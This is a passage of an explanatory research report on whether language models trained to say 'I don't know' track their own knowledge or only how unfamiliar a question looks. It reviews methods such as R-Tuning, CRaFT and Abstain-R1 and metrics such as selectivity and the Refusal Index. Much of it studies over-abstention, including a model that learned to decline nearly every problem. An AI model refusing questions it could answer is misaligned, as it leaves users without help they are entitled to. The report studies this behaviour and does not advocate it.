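# Does trained abstention track what a language model knows, or only how unfamiliar a question looks?

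## What does it mean for "I don't know" to track what a model knows?

A large language model learns to predict what comes next in text by training on a vast body of it. In the process, the model stores many facts, so it can answer factual questions without looking anything up. It can also produce an answer when it has stored nothing relevant. Researchers call a confident answer that is false or baseless a hallucination, and a reader who does not already know the fact cannot easily spot one.

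One remedy is to get the model to decline. *Know Your Limits*, a research survey by Wen, Yao and colleagues (2024), defines abstention as refusing to answer a query. It says a model may abstain because the question is ambiguous or unanswerable, because the model lacks the knowledge, or because the answer would conflict with human values, as with dangerous instructions. In this report, "abstention" means declining a factual question for lack of knowledge, typically with "I don't know". Models do this to some extent when prompted to. Developers reinforce it with abstention training, which rewards a model for declining questions it would otherwise get wrong.

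If a trained model now declines most of the questions it used to get wrong, it may have learned to decline when it doesn't know the answer. Or it may have learned to decline questions with certain surface features, such as those about obscure people. Either habit reduces errors on an ordinary test. The two lead to different behavior when a question looks easy but the model doesn't know the answer, or looks hard but the model does.

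### Four outcomes

Whether a model should have abstained depends on its would-be correctness, meaning whether the answer it would have given is right. Researchers usually find this out by making the model answer. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) first had OpenAI's GPT-4o answer 1,000 multiple-choice questions with four options and no way to decline. They then asked the same questions again with a fifth option for abstaining. Comparing two such rounds sorts each question into one of four outcomes.

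| | The model answers | The model declines |
|---|---|---|
| It would be right | Correct answer | Over-abstention |
| It would be wrong | Wrong answer | Abstention where it should |

Cheng, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Can AI Assistants Know What They Don't Know?*, call a similar grid "knowledge quadrants". Because a model may answer the same question correctly once and wrongly the next time, they drew ten answers to each trivia question and counted the question as known only if all ten were right. A lower threshold would have moved questions from "unknown" to "known" without any change in the model. Would-be correctness is therefore a probability, which researchers convert to a yes or no at a threshold they choose. It also slightly overstates knowledge, since a lucky guess counts as right, and blind guessing among four options succeeds a quarter of the time.

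Two rates summarise the grid. The first is how often a model declines questions it should decline, and the second, the over-abstention rate, is how often it declines questions it should answer. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) evaluates models with a similar pair. Selectivity is the first rate minus the second, and a high abstention rate is hard to interpret without it. In *PhantomBench*, Jung and Gonen (2026) tested models on invented terms and names. The models that abstained most on these also tended to abstain more on common, real ones, so part of their good results may have come from a general reluctance to answer.

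GPT-4o's results are an example of low selectivity. When forced to answer, it got 63.7% of the questions right. When it was allowed to abstain and falsely warned that some questions might have no correct answer, it declined 56.6%, answered 30.0% correctly and got 13.4% wrong. Its accuracy on the questions it answered rose only to 69.1%. Assuming its preferred answers stayed the same between rounds, it declined about 63% of the questions it would have got wrong and about 53% of those it would have got right, a selectivity of about 10 percentage points. This estimate is rough because its preferred answer actually stayed the same on only 82% of the questions.

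Many studies work with a graded score instead of a yes or no, such as the model's confidence or how often it declines over repeated tries. The usual summary is the AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). Here it is the chance that a randomly chosen question the model would get wrong has a higher score for abstaining than a randomly chosen question it would get right, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation 1.0. A bare yes-or-no decision also has an AUROC:

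AUROC = (1 + selectivity) / 2

By the rough figures above, GPT-4o's abstentions score about 0.55. But its confidence, measured by the probabilities it assigned to the answer options, separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.90. Those probabilities held a good deal of information about the model's errors, and its abstentions reflected that information only weakly.

AUROC differs from calibration, which is whether stated confidence matches the rate of success. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, give the example of a model that attaches 60% confidence to every answer and is right 60% of the time. The model is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is useless for choosing which questions to decline. In the studies they review, AUROCs for realistic factual questions cluster between 0.70 and 0.85. In their simulation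 with an AUROC of 0.71, cutting the error rate from 25% to 5% required discarding 52% of the correct answers. With an AUROC of 0.85, the loss was still about 28%.

### Three things a model might respond to

Surface cues are features of a question, such as its domain, its wording, the precision it demands and the obscurity of its subject, that correlate with how often models get such questions wrong. Someone who had never used the model could read a question about the exact date of a village council election in 1974 and reasonably predict that the model would fail. A model that abstains based on surface cues is making the same kind of prediction, and it need not use any information about itself.

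Entity familiarity is how strongly a model recognises the person, place or thing that a question is about. It depends on what the model absorbed in training, so two models can differ in it for the same name, and a reader can only estimate it. Familiarity is therefore self-knowledge in a thin sense, but it does not show whether the model knows the particular fact asked about. A model's familiarity with Marie Curie is the same whether the question concerns her birthplace or the name of her first landlord in Paris, and the model may well know the first and not the second. A model may also know a fact about an unfamiliar entity, such as an obscure village that appeared only once in its training data, in a sentence that gave that fact.

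Would-be correctness depends on both the model and the question. A model whose abstention tracked it would answer the question about Curie's birthplace, decline the one about her landlord, and answer the one question about the village that it could get right. We can't expect perfect tracking, because a model may have learned a falsehood as firmly as any truth. It is more sensible to ask how much better the model's abstentions track would-be correctness than they would if they depended only on cues and familiarity.

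The three are hard to separate because they are usually correlated. Famous subjects are familiar to most models, and models have usually stored more facts about them. Kumaran and colleagues tried to separate some of the possible explanations by predicting GPT-4o's abstentions from its first-round confidence, each question's general difficulty, how well retrieved documents matched the question, and ten numerical summaries of the question's topic and wording. Confidence had about ten times the effect of any other predictor. This is evidence that GPT-4o, which was prompted rather than specially trained to abstain, was not responding only to the type of question. It is weaker evidence against familiarity, which the analysis did not measure and which could itself raise confidence.

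### A worked example

Suppose a model is given 1,000 questions, half about famous subjects and half about obscure ones. If it had to answer all of them, it would get 450 of the 500 questions about famous subjects right but only 50 of the 500 about obscure subjects, for an overall accuracy of 50%.

If the model now declines every question about an obscure subject and answers the rest, it answers the 500 questions about famous subjects and gets 450 right, so its accuracy on answered questions rises from 50% to 90%. It has declined 450 of the 500 questions it would have got wrong and 50 of the 500 it would have got right, so its selectivity is 90% minus 10%, or 80 points.

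The AUROC is the probability that the rule correctly orders a randomly drawn would-be-wrong question and a randomly drawn would-be-right one, with ties counting half. The probability that the wrong one is obscure and the right one famous is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, and the rule orders all of these pairs correctly. Both questions come from the same group with probability 0.18, and these ties add 0.09. The total is 0.90, above the range that Yona and colleagues found in the literature.

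Within each group, the rule doesn't separate questions the model can answer from those it can't. The model answers every question about famous subjects, including the 50 it gets wrong, and declines every question about obscure ones, including the 50 it could have answered. The rule's AUROC is therefore 0.5 in both groups, the same as chance.

By comparison, a tracking model with the same knowledge declines 90% of the questions it would get wrong and 10% of those it would get right, whatever the subject.

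| Questions declined | Famous, would be right (450) | Famous, would be wrong (50) | Obscure, would be right (50) | Obscure, would be wrong (450) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obscurity rule | 0 | 0 | 50 | 450 | 500 |
| Tracking model | 45 | 45 | 5 | 405 | 500 |

Each model declines 500 questions, 450 of which it would have answered incorrectly. Both models have 90% accuracy on the questions they answer, a selectivity of 80 points, and an AUROC of 0.90. Any metric computed only from the four overall totals is the same for both models. Within each group, however, the tracking model's AUROC is still 0.90, while the obscurity rule's is 0.5.

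The overall score also depends on which questions are chosen. With 800 famous subjects and 200 obscure ones, and each group's accuracy unchanged, the obscurity rule's AUROC falls to 0.83. If the groups were again equal in size but the model were right on 60% of famous subjects and 40% of obscure ones, it would fall to 0.60. The rule is the same in both cases, but its score falls because obscurity and error coincide less closely in the test.

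Work on detecting hallucinations has the same difficulty. *The Detectability Gap* (2026) shows that when wrong answers fall into two kinds, a detector's overall score is the average of its scores on each, weighted by how common each kind is. The overall score can therefore change with the proportions even if the detector performs the same on each kind. *LLM Hallucination Detection via Low-rank Multilinear Decomposition* (2026) compares different answers to the same question. A method that gives every answer to a question the same score must get exactly 50% in that comparison, whatever it scores when answers to all questions are pooled. HARP, a detector that scores answers individually, still dropped noticeably on TruthfulQA, a set of factual questions, which suggests that more of its pooled success came from differences between questions.

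Another check is to test how well a method works with only the text. *PARALLAX* (2026) applies this check to detectors with AUROCs above 0.85 on Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. On two test sets, a text-only baseline outperformed one of these detectors. A detector can therefore have a high AUROC with little or no information about the model's state.

### Measuring tracking directly

Common scores have a more basic fault as well: they mix up tracking with caution. Accuracy on answered questions tends to rise when a model declines more, even if it chooses what to decline no better than before. Pan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?*, set out to measure tracking on its own. Their Refusal Index is the rank correlation, across questions, between the probability that a model declines and the probability that its answer is wrong:

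Refusal Index = Corr(Rank(rᵢ), Rank(wᵢ))

Here rᵢ is the probability that the model declines question i, and wᵢ is the probability that it errs on it. An index of 1 means that the more likely the model is to err on a question, the more likely it is to decline it. An index of 0 means that the order of the questions by rᵢ is unrelated to their order by wᵢ. Because the index depends only on these orders, a model cannot raise it simply by declining all questions more often.

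A single run gives one decision per question and no probabilities, so Pan and colleagues estimate the index in two passes. In the first, the model may answer or decline. In the second, they put the declined questions to it again with an instruction always to answer. Together the passes fill in the four outcomes. The method then assumes two hidden quantities behind each question, a tendency to decline and a tendency to err, which follow a joint normal distribution with correlation ρ. The model declines when the first passes a threshold fixed by its overall refusal rate, and errs when the second passes a threshold fixed by its overall error rate. The estimate of ρ is the value that makes the four observed counts most likely, and a standard formula turns it into the index:

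Refusal Index = (6/π) × arcsin(ρ/2)

The normal assumption is a convenience, but it fitted better on average than the three alternatives Pan and colleagues tested. They also checked the index against a method that takes more computation, which samples each question 100 times to estimate how often the model declines. The index had an 85% correlation with the AUROC from that method.

The study covered 16 models released in 2024 and 2025, including versions of Claude, GPT-4.1, Gemini, Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek, and five datasets. The main dataset was SimpleQA, which has 4,326 short factual questions, each with a single agreed answer. PreciseWikiQA added 2,000 questions drawn from Wikipedia passages. The other three gave the model a text that was false, self-contradictory or missing the answer, so they test how the model uses a document more than what it remembers.

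On SimpleQA, the index ranged from 0.12 for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite to 0.52 for Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude 3.5 Haiku. By these estimates, all the models tracked their errors to some degree, but none scored near 1. Models that knew more did not track their errors much better, as differences in the share of correct answers accounted for only about 24% of the variation in the index. GPT-4.1 answered 34% of the questions correctly and scored 0.28, while Claude 3.5 Haiku declined 93%, answered 2% correctly and scored 0.52. Model family predicted the index better than size or accuracy did, which Pan and colleagues attribute to differences in training.

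Telling models to be cautious made them decline more questions but didn't make them much better at choosing which ones to decline. In tests of five models with four prompts, from mildly to very cautious, the index varied by 9% of its average, compared with 19% for accuracy on answered questions and 39% for the refusal rate.

The index is noisier than that average suggests. It varied by 23% for Gemma 3 12B, and the published confidence interval for that model on SimpleQA, from −0.07 to 0.19, does not contain the estimate of 0.25, so that entry deserves little weight. The ranking of models also changed across datasets and prompts, with agreement of 0.47 on a scale where 1 means identical rankings and chance gives 0.25. When five models were given documents, their index averaged 0.24 if the text contradicted itself and 0.32 if it lacked the answer, compared with 0.48 on the Wikipedia questions.

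A larger limitation for distinguishing cues from knowledge is that the index is calculated from the same four totals as the other scores. Both models in the worked example score about 0.95. That is far above any real model on SimpleQA, but the example is artificially tidy, and few real question sets divide so cleanly by fame. Calculating the index separately for famous and obscure subjects would distinguish the two models. The tracking model would score about 0.90 in each group, while the obscurity rule would score zero, the value the published code returns for a model that declines nothing or everything. Pan and colleagues report the index only for whole datasets, so Claude Sonnet 4's 0.52 could reflect a sense of which answers would be wrong, an ability to recognize obscure subjects, or both.

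## How is abstention trained, and why might training teach a cue instead?

The simplest way to train abstention is to find which questions a model gets wrong and teach it to decline them. The training labels come from the model's own errors, but surface cues and familiarity predict most of the same labels. Training may therefore teach the model to use these cues instead of tracking its errors.

### The basic recipe

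Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023) developed *R-Tuning*, an early form of abstention training that later studies often use as a baseline. They started with three small models, OpenLLaMA-3B, LLaMA-7B and LLaMA-13B (the numbers are billions of parameters), and a set of questions with known answers. The method has four steps.

1. Put every training question to the original model once.
2. Compare each answer with the correct one, and sort the questions into a "certain" set that the model got right and an "uncertain" set that it got wrong.
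3. Write the response that the model should learn. In the main version, this is the correct answer, then a fixed question about whether the model is sure, and then "I am sure" or "I am unsure", depending on the set. In a variant, a phrase such as "It is not known" replaces the answer to every uncertain question.
4. Fine-tune the model on these responses, which means training it further on this smaller set of examples.

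Suppose a model is asked which country Georgi Parvanov is a citizen of. If it replies "Bulgaria", it is trained to give that answer and add that it is sure. If it replies "Romania", it is trained to answer "Bulgaria" and add that it is unsure or, in the variant, to decline. The training signal therefore depends on whether that particular model can answer correctly, though one try per question is only a rough measure of this.

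To test whether abstention carried over to new subjects, Zhang and colleagues used ParaRel, a set of short factual questions in 31 domains. They trained on 15 domains and tested on new questions from those domains and from the other 16. They split MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects, similarly. When trained with the variant, LLaMA-13B answered 44% of the ParaRel questions from the trained domains and got 87% of those right. After ordinary fine-tuning, which teaches the model to answer everything, it got 67% right. In the new domains, the model trained with the variant answered 30% of the questions and got 76% of those right, compared with 42% after ordinary fine-tuning.

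Zhang and colleagues don't report selectivity, but they give the original model's accuracy on all the questions and on those the tuned model answered. Together with the answer rates, these figures imply the following.

| Model and test | Declined, of questions the original model got wrong | Declined, of questions it got right | Selectivity (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B, ParaRel, trained domains | 80% | 16% | 65 |
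| LLaMA-7B, ParaRel, new domains | 84% | 49% | 36 |
| LLaMA-13B, ParaRel, trained domains | 84% | 17% | 67 |
| LLaMA-13B, ParaRel, new domains | 86% | 40% | 46 |
| LLaMA-7B, MMLU, trained subjects | 92% | 85% | 7 |
| LLaMA-7B, MMLU, new subjects | 89% | 82% | 8 |
| LLaMA-13B, MMLU, trained subjects | 68% | 43% | 25 |
| LLaMA-13B, MMLU, new subjects | 65% | 37% | 29 |

On ParaRel, the models kept much of their selectivity in new domains, but they declined far more of the questions they could have answered. This could mean that the new subjects looked unfamiliar and that this was enough to make the models refuse. The low MMLU figures for LLaMA-7B are less informative, because the original model barely beat chance on that benchmark and no method can predict which blind guesses will be right.

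For the main version of R-Tuning, Zhang and colleagues ranked answers by confidence and computed average precision, which is high when correct answers come near the top. In the new ParaRel domains, R-Tuning scored higher than ordinary fine-tuning with LLaMA-13B (77.3 versus 64.1) but lower with LLaMA-7B (74.6 versus 78.1). Average precision also rises when a model knows more, so even where R-Tuning scored higher, the difference doesn't reflect only how well confidence tracks knowledge.

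### Is refusal a general skill?

R-Tuning's most striking results came from questions that have no answer. FalseQA contains questions that contradict common sense, such as why mice can catch cats. NEC asks about invented things, such as how long a creature called Leogoteo lives. After R-Tuning, LLaMA-7B refused 96.62% of the FalseQA questions and 99.18% of the NEC questions, compared with 18.35% and 20.55% after ordinary fine-tuning. Zhang and colleagues concluded from these results and tests on several tasks that refusal is a "meta-skill" that a model learns in one setting and can apply in others.

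The best argument for this claim is the variety of the tasks. In one experiment, Zhang and colleagues trained a model on a mixture of five datasets that required it to recall facts, choose exam answers, combine documents or check claims against evidence. They then tested it on a sixth dataset, HaluEval, where it again had higher average precision than a model given ordinary fine-tuning. Few topics or turns of phrase mark a hard question in all of these tasks, but this particular model got the hard questions wrong in every one. The method also worked without correct answers. When Zhang and colleagues marked as uncertain the half of the questions on which the model's ten sampled answers disagreed most, average precision was higher in eight of twelve comparisons. The model seems to have learned to use some internal sign of uncertainty that isn't specific to any one task.

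This argument works well against a narrow cue, such as a list of difficult topics, but is much weaker against familiarity, which is also internal to the model and available in every task. Later evidence on transfer has been less encouraging too. *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, a study of how individual training examples affect abstention, cites earlier work in which abstention learned through instruction tuning did not generalize well across domains and models. In *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a model's trained refusals disappeared once the prompt no longer included instructions to refuse.

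The results on unanswerable questions also don't show selectivity, because Zhang and colleagues tested only the unanswerable part of each set. A model that refused everything would have scored 100%. *What Models Know, How Well They Know It* (2026) later applied R-Tuning to Llama 3.2-3B and tested both parts of NEC. The model expressed uncertainty on all of the unanswerable questions and on 94.45% of the answerable ones. This was a different model with different training data, so the original models may have done better. But the result shows that a model can refuse nearly every question about invented things and still barely distinguish them from answerable questions.

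### Why correct labels are not enough

In the worked example of famous and obscure subjects, labels based on the model's errors would all be accurate, but the rule "decline if the subject is obscure" would still match 900 of the 1,000 labels.

Fine-tuning minimizes a loss, which is higher when the model gives less probability to the responses it should produce. A model that gave answering and declining a 50% chance each would have an average loss of 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2). A model that used only the subject's obscurity could give declining a 90% chance for obscure subjects and a 10% chance for famous ones, which would cut the loss by about half, to 0.33.

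The other half still leaves room for improvement. If the model has an internal signal of which particular answers will be wrong, using it would reduce the loss further. Memorizing which famous subjects in the training data came with a refusal would also reduce the loss, but it wouldn't help with new questions. What the model learns depends on how easily it can use each kind of information, and the accuracy of the labels doesn't determine that.

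The data for R-Tuning contained correlations of this kind. Zhang and colleagues also gave the training questions to GPT-3.5, and in 13 of 15 combinations of model and dataset, its answers varied more on the questions that the smaller model had got wrong. Part of the label therefore reflected properties of the question that affected quite different models. In 13 of 15 combinations, the text of the uncertain questions was also less predictable to the smaller model on average, before it had produced any answer. Zhang and colleagues took both results as support for their method, because they show that the uncertain questions are harder. The results also show how much of the label a model could predict from difficulty or familiarity.

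### A default response to the unfamiliar

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2025), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, propose a mechanism by which accurate labels could teach a fairly crude habit. When a training question concerns something the model already knows about, its existing associations help it learn the right response. When the question is unfamiliar, the model has little to connect it with the response. It can still reduce its total loss by treating all unfamiliar questions alike and giving the response that fits them best on average:

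P_unf = the distribution P that minimizes Σ L(P, sᵢ) over the unfamiliar training examples

Here sᵢ is the response or reward that training attaches to example i, and L is the loss. Kang and colleagues call P_unf a "blind guess" because it doesn't depend on the question. They predicted that a fine-tuned model would default to P_unf on other unfamiliar questions.

They tested this mainly on Llama 2 7B by changing the responses to unfamiliar training questions and keeping everything else fixed. In one MMLU experiment, the correct option was equally often A, B, C or D for familiar training questions, but always B or C for unfamiliar ones. On new questions, the model favored the right option when the material was familiar, and its predictions moved toward an even split between B and C as the material became less familiar. When the correct options for unfamiliar training questions were spread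 evenly across all four letters, its predictions moved toward an even split among all four instead.

Kang and colleagues trained three versions of a model on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions. The first was trained to give the true answer to every question, and it gave more wrong answers as the test questions became less familiar. The second was trained to say "I don't know" to unfamiliar questions, and as the test questions became less familiar, it said this more often instead of answering wrongly. The third was trained to say "I don't know" equally often but to randomly chosen questions, and its rate of abstention did not vary with familiarity. The choice of questions paired with "I don't know" in training therefore determined when the model abstained.

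Reinforcement learning, in which the model tries out responses and training makes the higher-reward ones more likely, produced the same pattern. Kang and colleagues gave +2 for a correct answer and −3 for a wrong one. The models guessed on unfamiliar questions when abstaining also scored −3, but abstained on them when it scored 0. If abstaining scores 0, a model that is right with probability p expects 2p − 3(1 − p) = 5p − 3 points from answering, so it should answer only if p is above 0.6.

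These experiments are strong evidence that how training handles unfamiliar examples controls how a model responds to unfamiliar inputs. They show less clearly what makes an input unfamiliar to the model. Kang and colleagues measured unfamiliarity by the original model's failures. For TriviaQA, they counted its wrong answers in 12 tries. A question about Marie Curie's first landlord and one about an unheard-of village could both score 12, so the results don't show whether the model is responding to a missing fact or to an unfamiliar subject. The test questions also came from the same datasets as the training questions, so any cue that worked in training would have worked in the test.

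The mechanism suggests where unfamiliarity and lack of knowledge would affect abstention differently. The model refuses by default when nothing else pushes it toward an answer. Refusal tuning should therefore work better on unassociated hallucinations, which depend little on what the model learned about the subject, than on associated ones, where strong associations with a familiar subject produce the wrong answer.

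### When similar questions get opposite labels

Labels based on correctness can also train a model to respond in opposite ways to similar questions. A language model turns each question into a long list of numbers, and researchers can compare two such lists by their cosine similarity, which is 1 if they point in the same direction. Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice*, compared questions this way in an R-Tuning-style training set. For each question marked for refusal, they looked for the most similar one marked for answering, and a substantial share had a match above 0.97. They call this a static conflict. The model represents the two questions almost identically, though their wording may differ, and training pushes it to answer one and say "I don't know" to the other. Because the model can't easily separate them, it may end up refusing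 both.

If this is right, over-abstention results from a coarse boundary. The model's representation of a question captures its subject and type well but gives little indication of whether the model would answer it correctly, so training teaches the model to abstain throughout regions that contain many errors. The threshold of 0.97 is less strict than it sounds, since language models often give fairly unrelated texts similar representations. Zhu and colleagues' mathematical argument that correctness jumps abruptly between neighboring questions isn't convincing, because the model's answer probabilities change smoothly with its representation. The overlap they measured doesn't depend on that argument.

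They describe a second problem, dynamic conflict, which arises because fine-tuning changes what a model can answer. They briefly trained Llama 3 8B on MMLU questions it already answered well. The probability it gave the correct option then rose on 69% of the questions where that probability had been below 50%. Training on labels based on the original model can therefore teach the tuned model to decline questions it has become able to answer.

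In the main test with Llama 3 8B, refusal training cut wrong answers on TriviaQA from 33.2% of all questions to 13.2%, but correct answers also fell, from 66.8% to 45.4%. Ordinary fine-tuning, with no refusals in the data, reduced correct answers to 55.0%, which leaves about 10 of the 21 lost points attributable to the refusal labels.

Zhu and colleagues' remedy, CRaFT, selects training examples by certainty as well as correctness. Among the questions the model got wrong, it keeps those on which the model was least certain and drops those on which the model improved during the brief training. On TriviaQA, this lowered wrong answers further, to 10.9%, but also lowered correct answers slightly, to 43.5%. Across two models and four datasets, CRaFT gave fewer correct answers than the basic recipe in seven of eight comparisons. It improved Zhu and colleagues' own score, which combines errors and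 correct answers, but there is little sign that it led models to resume answering questions they knew but had started to refuse.

CRaFT removes many confident errors, questions the model answers with certainty but gets wrong, from the refusal examples. The refusal labels then depend more on the model's certainty and less on whether its answer is correct. This makes the labels more consistent, but it gives the model fewer examples from which to learn to decline questions it would confidently get wrong. The evaluation would not reveal this effect because it reports only the overall shares of correct, wrong and refused responses for each dataset.

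### Rewards that depend on the question or on the model

Reinforcement learning lets developers directly reward the decision to abstain. *Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) used about the simplest possible version to train Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on school mathematics problems. A correct answer earned 1 point, "I don't know" earned 0, and a wrong answer lost λ points. A model with probability p of being right has an expected score of p − λ(1 − p) if it answers, so it should answer when p is above λ/(1 + λ).

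With a penalty of about 9.4 for a wrong answer, the model should have answered only the problems on which it was more than 90% reliable. Instead it declined at least 99% of new problems, including every one it had solved in all eight attempts before training. With a penalty of about 2.9, it answered 94%. It declined 11% of the problems it had originally solved in at most five of eight attempts, compared with 1% of the rest, so its abstention tracked its reliability somewhat, but not much. Although the reward was based on correctness, the high penalty led the model to decline almost everything, because learning to decline one problem made it decline others. These problems required reasoning, so they don't directly test recall, but this spread could matter for factual questions too.

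Several newer methods try to tie the reward more closely to each question. In *REIN* (2026), the model samples a group of answers during training. If at least one is correct, the reward favors answering; otherwise, it favors "I don't know". *KARL* (2026) also uses the model's current answers to estimate whether it can solve a question. The labels can therefore change as the model learns, which addresses the problem of stale labels that Zhu and colleagues described. But *REIN* acknowledges that a model may still know the answer even if every sampled answer is wrong.

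Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026) use a different reward in *Abstain-R1*. Each question is labelled answerable or unanswerable, and the label is the same for every model. An unanswerable question might ask for the value of x² + y without giving any information about y. They first fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on 4,600 examples with written reasoning, then used reinforcement learning on a largely mathematical dataset in which each answerable problem has an unanswerable partner. Apart from a point for correct formatting, the rewards were as follows.

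| Label of the question | Correct answer | Wrong answer | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answerable | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Unanswerable | none exists | 0 | 0.3, or 1 if the model also explains correctly what is missing |

During the reinforcement learning stage, a wrong answer to an answerable question earns more reward than "I don't know", so a model that doesn't know the answer does best by guessing. This makes sense for the problem Liang and colleagues want to solve, which is that models invent missing conditions instead of pointing out that they are missing. But it means that under the ideal policy, abstention depends only on information in the question, not on whether the model knows the answer.

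Liang and colleagues' model learned the intended distinction fairly well. On their main test, it declined 68.1% of the unanswerable questions, up from 9.4% before training, while refusals of answerable questions rose only from 18.8% to 20.4%. A model that had merely become more reluctant would also have declined many more of the answerable questions. When they removed the penalty for declining answerable questions, refusals rose to 82.4% of the unanswerable questions but also to 36.2% of the answerable ones.

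The same test can't show whether the model declined the answerable questions it would have got wrong, because Liang and colleagues did not make it answer them. Results on outside data were uneven. On questions about Carnatic music, which was not in the training data, refusals rose by 5.8 points for unanswerable questions and 3.5 points for answerable ones, so most of the change was general caution. On PopQA, which asks about famous and obscure entities, refusals rose by 24.8 points for unanswerable questions and 3.4 points for answerable ones. The rewards came from the labels in both cases, so even the larger gain is evidence that the model got better at recognizing unanswerable questions, not evidence of self-knowledge.

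### Grading how well a model knows each fact

*What Models Know, How Well They Know It* stays closer to the original recipe but replaces the single try with a graded score. For each question, Llama 3.2-3B gives five answers, each time after seeing a different set of three example questions. A larger model judges whether each answer is correct, and the knowledge score KS is the share that are. During fine-tuning, each example then has the weight

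w = (5 × KS + 1) / 6

so a fact the model always gets right counts six times as much as one it never gets right. If the score is zero, the training response is the correct answer followed by a special marker for "I don't know". The signal depends on would-be correctness, as in R-Tuning, but a single unlucky answer no longer puts a question in the "unknown" group.

At test time the model answers every question and may add the marker, so researchers can check whether each flagged answer was right. This is a better test than counting refusals because it shows how many flagged and unflagged answers were right or wrong without a second round of testing. The published rates imply the following selectivities for knowledge-weighted fine-tuning and R-Tuning on the same base model.

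| Test questions | R-Tuning: wrong answers flagged / right answers flagged | Selectivity | Knowledge-weighted: wrong answers flagged / right answers flagged | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval (general knowledge) | 90% / 50% | 39 | 56% / 11% | 45 |
| MedQA (medicine) | 90% / 75% | 14 | 51% / 22% | 30 |
| SciQ (science) | 74% / 44% | 29 | 22% / 4% | 19 |
| RefuNQ, answerable part (not used in training) | 92% / 73% | 19 | 55% / 20% | 35 |
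| SelfAware, answerable part (not used in training) | 94% / 71% | 24 | 53% / 17% | 36 |

The new method was more selective on four of the five sets, including both that were not used in training. *What Models Know, How Well They Know It* emphasizes the method's much lower rate of needless flags, but this is partly because it flagged fewer answers overall, and on SciQ it missed most of the errors. Still, its abstentions on new datasets gave useful information about which answers were wrong.

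The marker's position gives a hint about where that information comes from. A model that writes the marker after its answer can take the answer into account, while one that writes it first can use only the question and its reaction to the question. Moving the marker to the start led to more needless flags but also caught more errors, and the implied selectivity was at least as high on all three training datasets (about 50, 31 and 35 points). So the model could apparently anticipate its errors about as well before answering as after. This would be true whether the model sensed a missing fact or responded to an unfamiliar subject.

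None of these figures separates familiar subjects from unfamiliar ones, so a shortcut based on familiarity could pass the test. In a further experiment, the prompt included a passage with the relevant facts, and the share of correct answers that the model flagged fell from 11.4% to 3.5% on HaluEval and from 3.7% to 1.4% on SciQ. The questions were the same, so the change must have come from the passage, which is some evidence against a rule based only on the question. But the model may have responded to the presence of a helpful-looking text rather than to having the answer. Distinguishing the two would require a test with a passage that lacks the answer.

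The training signal affects whether a model abstains on questions with no settled answer. The unanswerable part of SelfAware contains such questions, for example about philosophy or the distant future. The knowledge-weighted model flagged only 16% of these, compared with 42% of the answerable questions. Abstain-R1 declined 91.4% of the unanswerable questions, but it started from a model that already declined 82.3%, so its training accounts for only part of the difference. The knowledge-weighted model had learned to flag factual questions of the kind it tended to get wrong, and this did not extend to questions that nobody can answer.

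## Can an outsider predict a model's errors as well as the model can?

Abstention training rewards a model for using anything that predicts its errors, and much of that information may be visible in the question. Researchers can measure how much by training an outsider, a separate predictor that learns from a record of which questions the model got right but has no access to the model's internal state. If the outsider predicts errors on new questions as well as the model does, the model's success is not evidence of self-knowledge.

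*In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) uses hunger to illustrate what philosophers call privileged access. You know you are hungry without watching yourself, while other people have to infer it from your face or what you say. Language models can appear to have privileged access when they don't. After writing a sentence, one model correctly reported its own sampling temperature, a setting that controls how random its output is. Later work found that its reports followed the style of the sentence, which anyone could read, rather than the setting.

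### What the comparison can establish

If an outsider predicts a model's errors as well as the model does, the model may still have self-knowledge, since the two could reach the same score in different ways. If the model predicts them better, its advantage may come only from being better at judging which questions are hard. A fair test therefore needs an outsider of similar ability that has learned from the same data.

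*Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) builds this requirement into its definition of introspection. A model knows a fact about itself by introspection if it reports the fact correctly and a stronger model, given the first model's training data and the same question, does not. One of the paper's examples is the fact "I am bad at 3-digit multiplication". If the first model had received a lot of negative feedback on its multiplication, another model could draw the same conclusion from that feedback, so the first model's report would probably not be introspective. Abstention training provides this kind of feedback. A model that learned from it that it usually gets questions about obscure villages wrong would have learned something true about itself, but not by introspection.

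Binder and colleagues tested the definition on simple properties of a model's responses, such as the second character of its answer to a prompt. They trained Llama 70B to predict these properties of its own responses and trained GPT-4o on the same facts about Llama 70B. Llama 70B's predictions were 17 percentage points more accurate. The advantage did not extend to predicting long outputs, such as a story, and later results with this design are mixed. In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B learned to judge claims about their own behavior, and each judged claims about the other model as accurately as that model judged claims about itself. Neither study tested predictions of whether a model's answers would be correct, which is what matters for abstention.

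Studies on this question mostly test predictors instead of models that abstain. Some fine-tune a language model to predict whether an answer will be right. Others train a probe, a small classifier that uses a model's activations (the numbers it computes while processing a question). These studies provide a baseline for abstaining models, since a model's selectivity is only impressive if an outsider can't match it. They also show what information the model has available, but not whether its abstentions use it. For example, GPT-4o's confidence separated right from wrong answers far better than its abstentions did.

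### Shortcuts in the questions

Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025), in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, separate two kinds of information that could predict a model's error: question-side information, such as the question's topic or form, which is the same for every model, and model-side information, such as whether a particular model has stored the fact. They count only the use of model-side information as self-awareness, and describe several ways a predictor can succeed on common test sets without model-side information.

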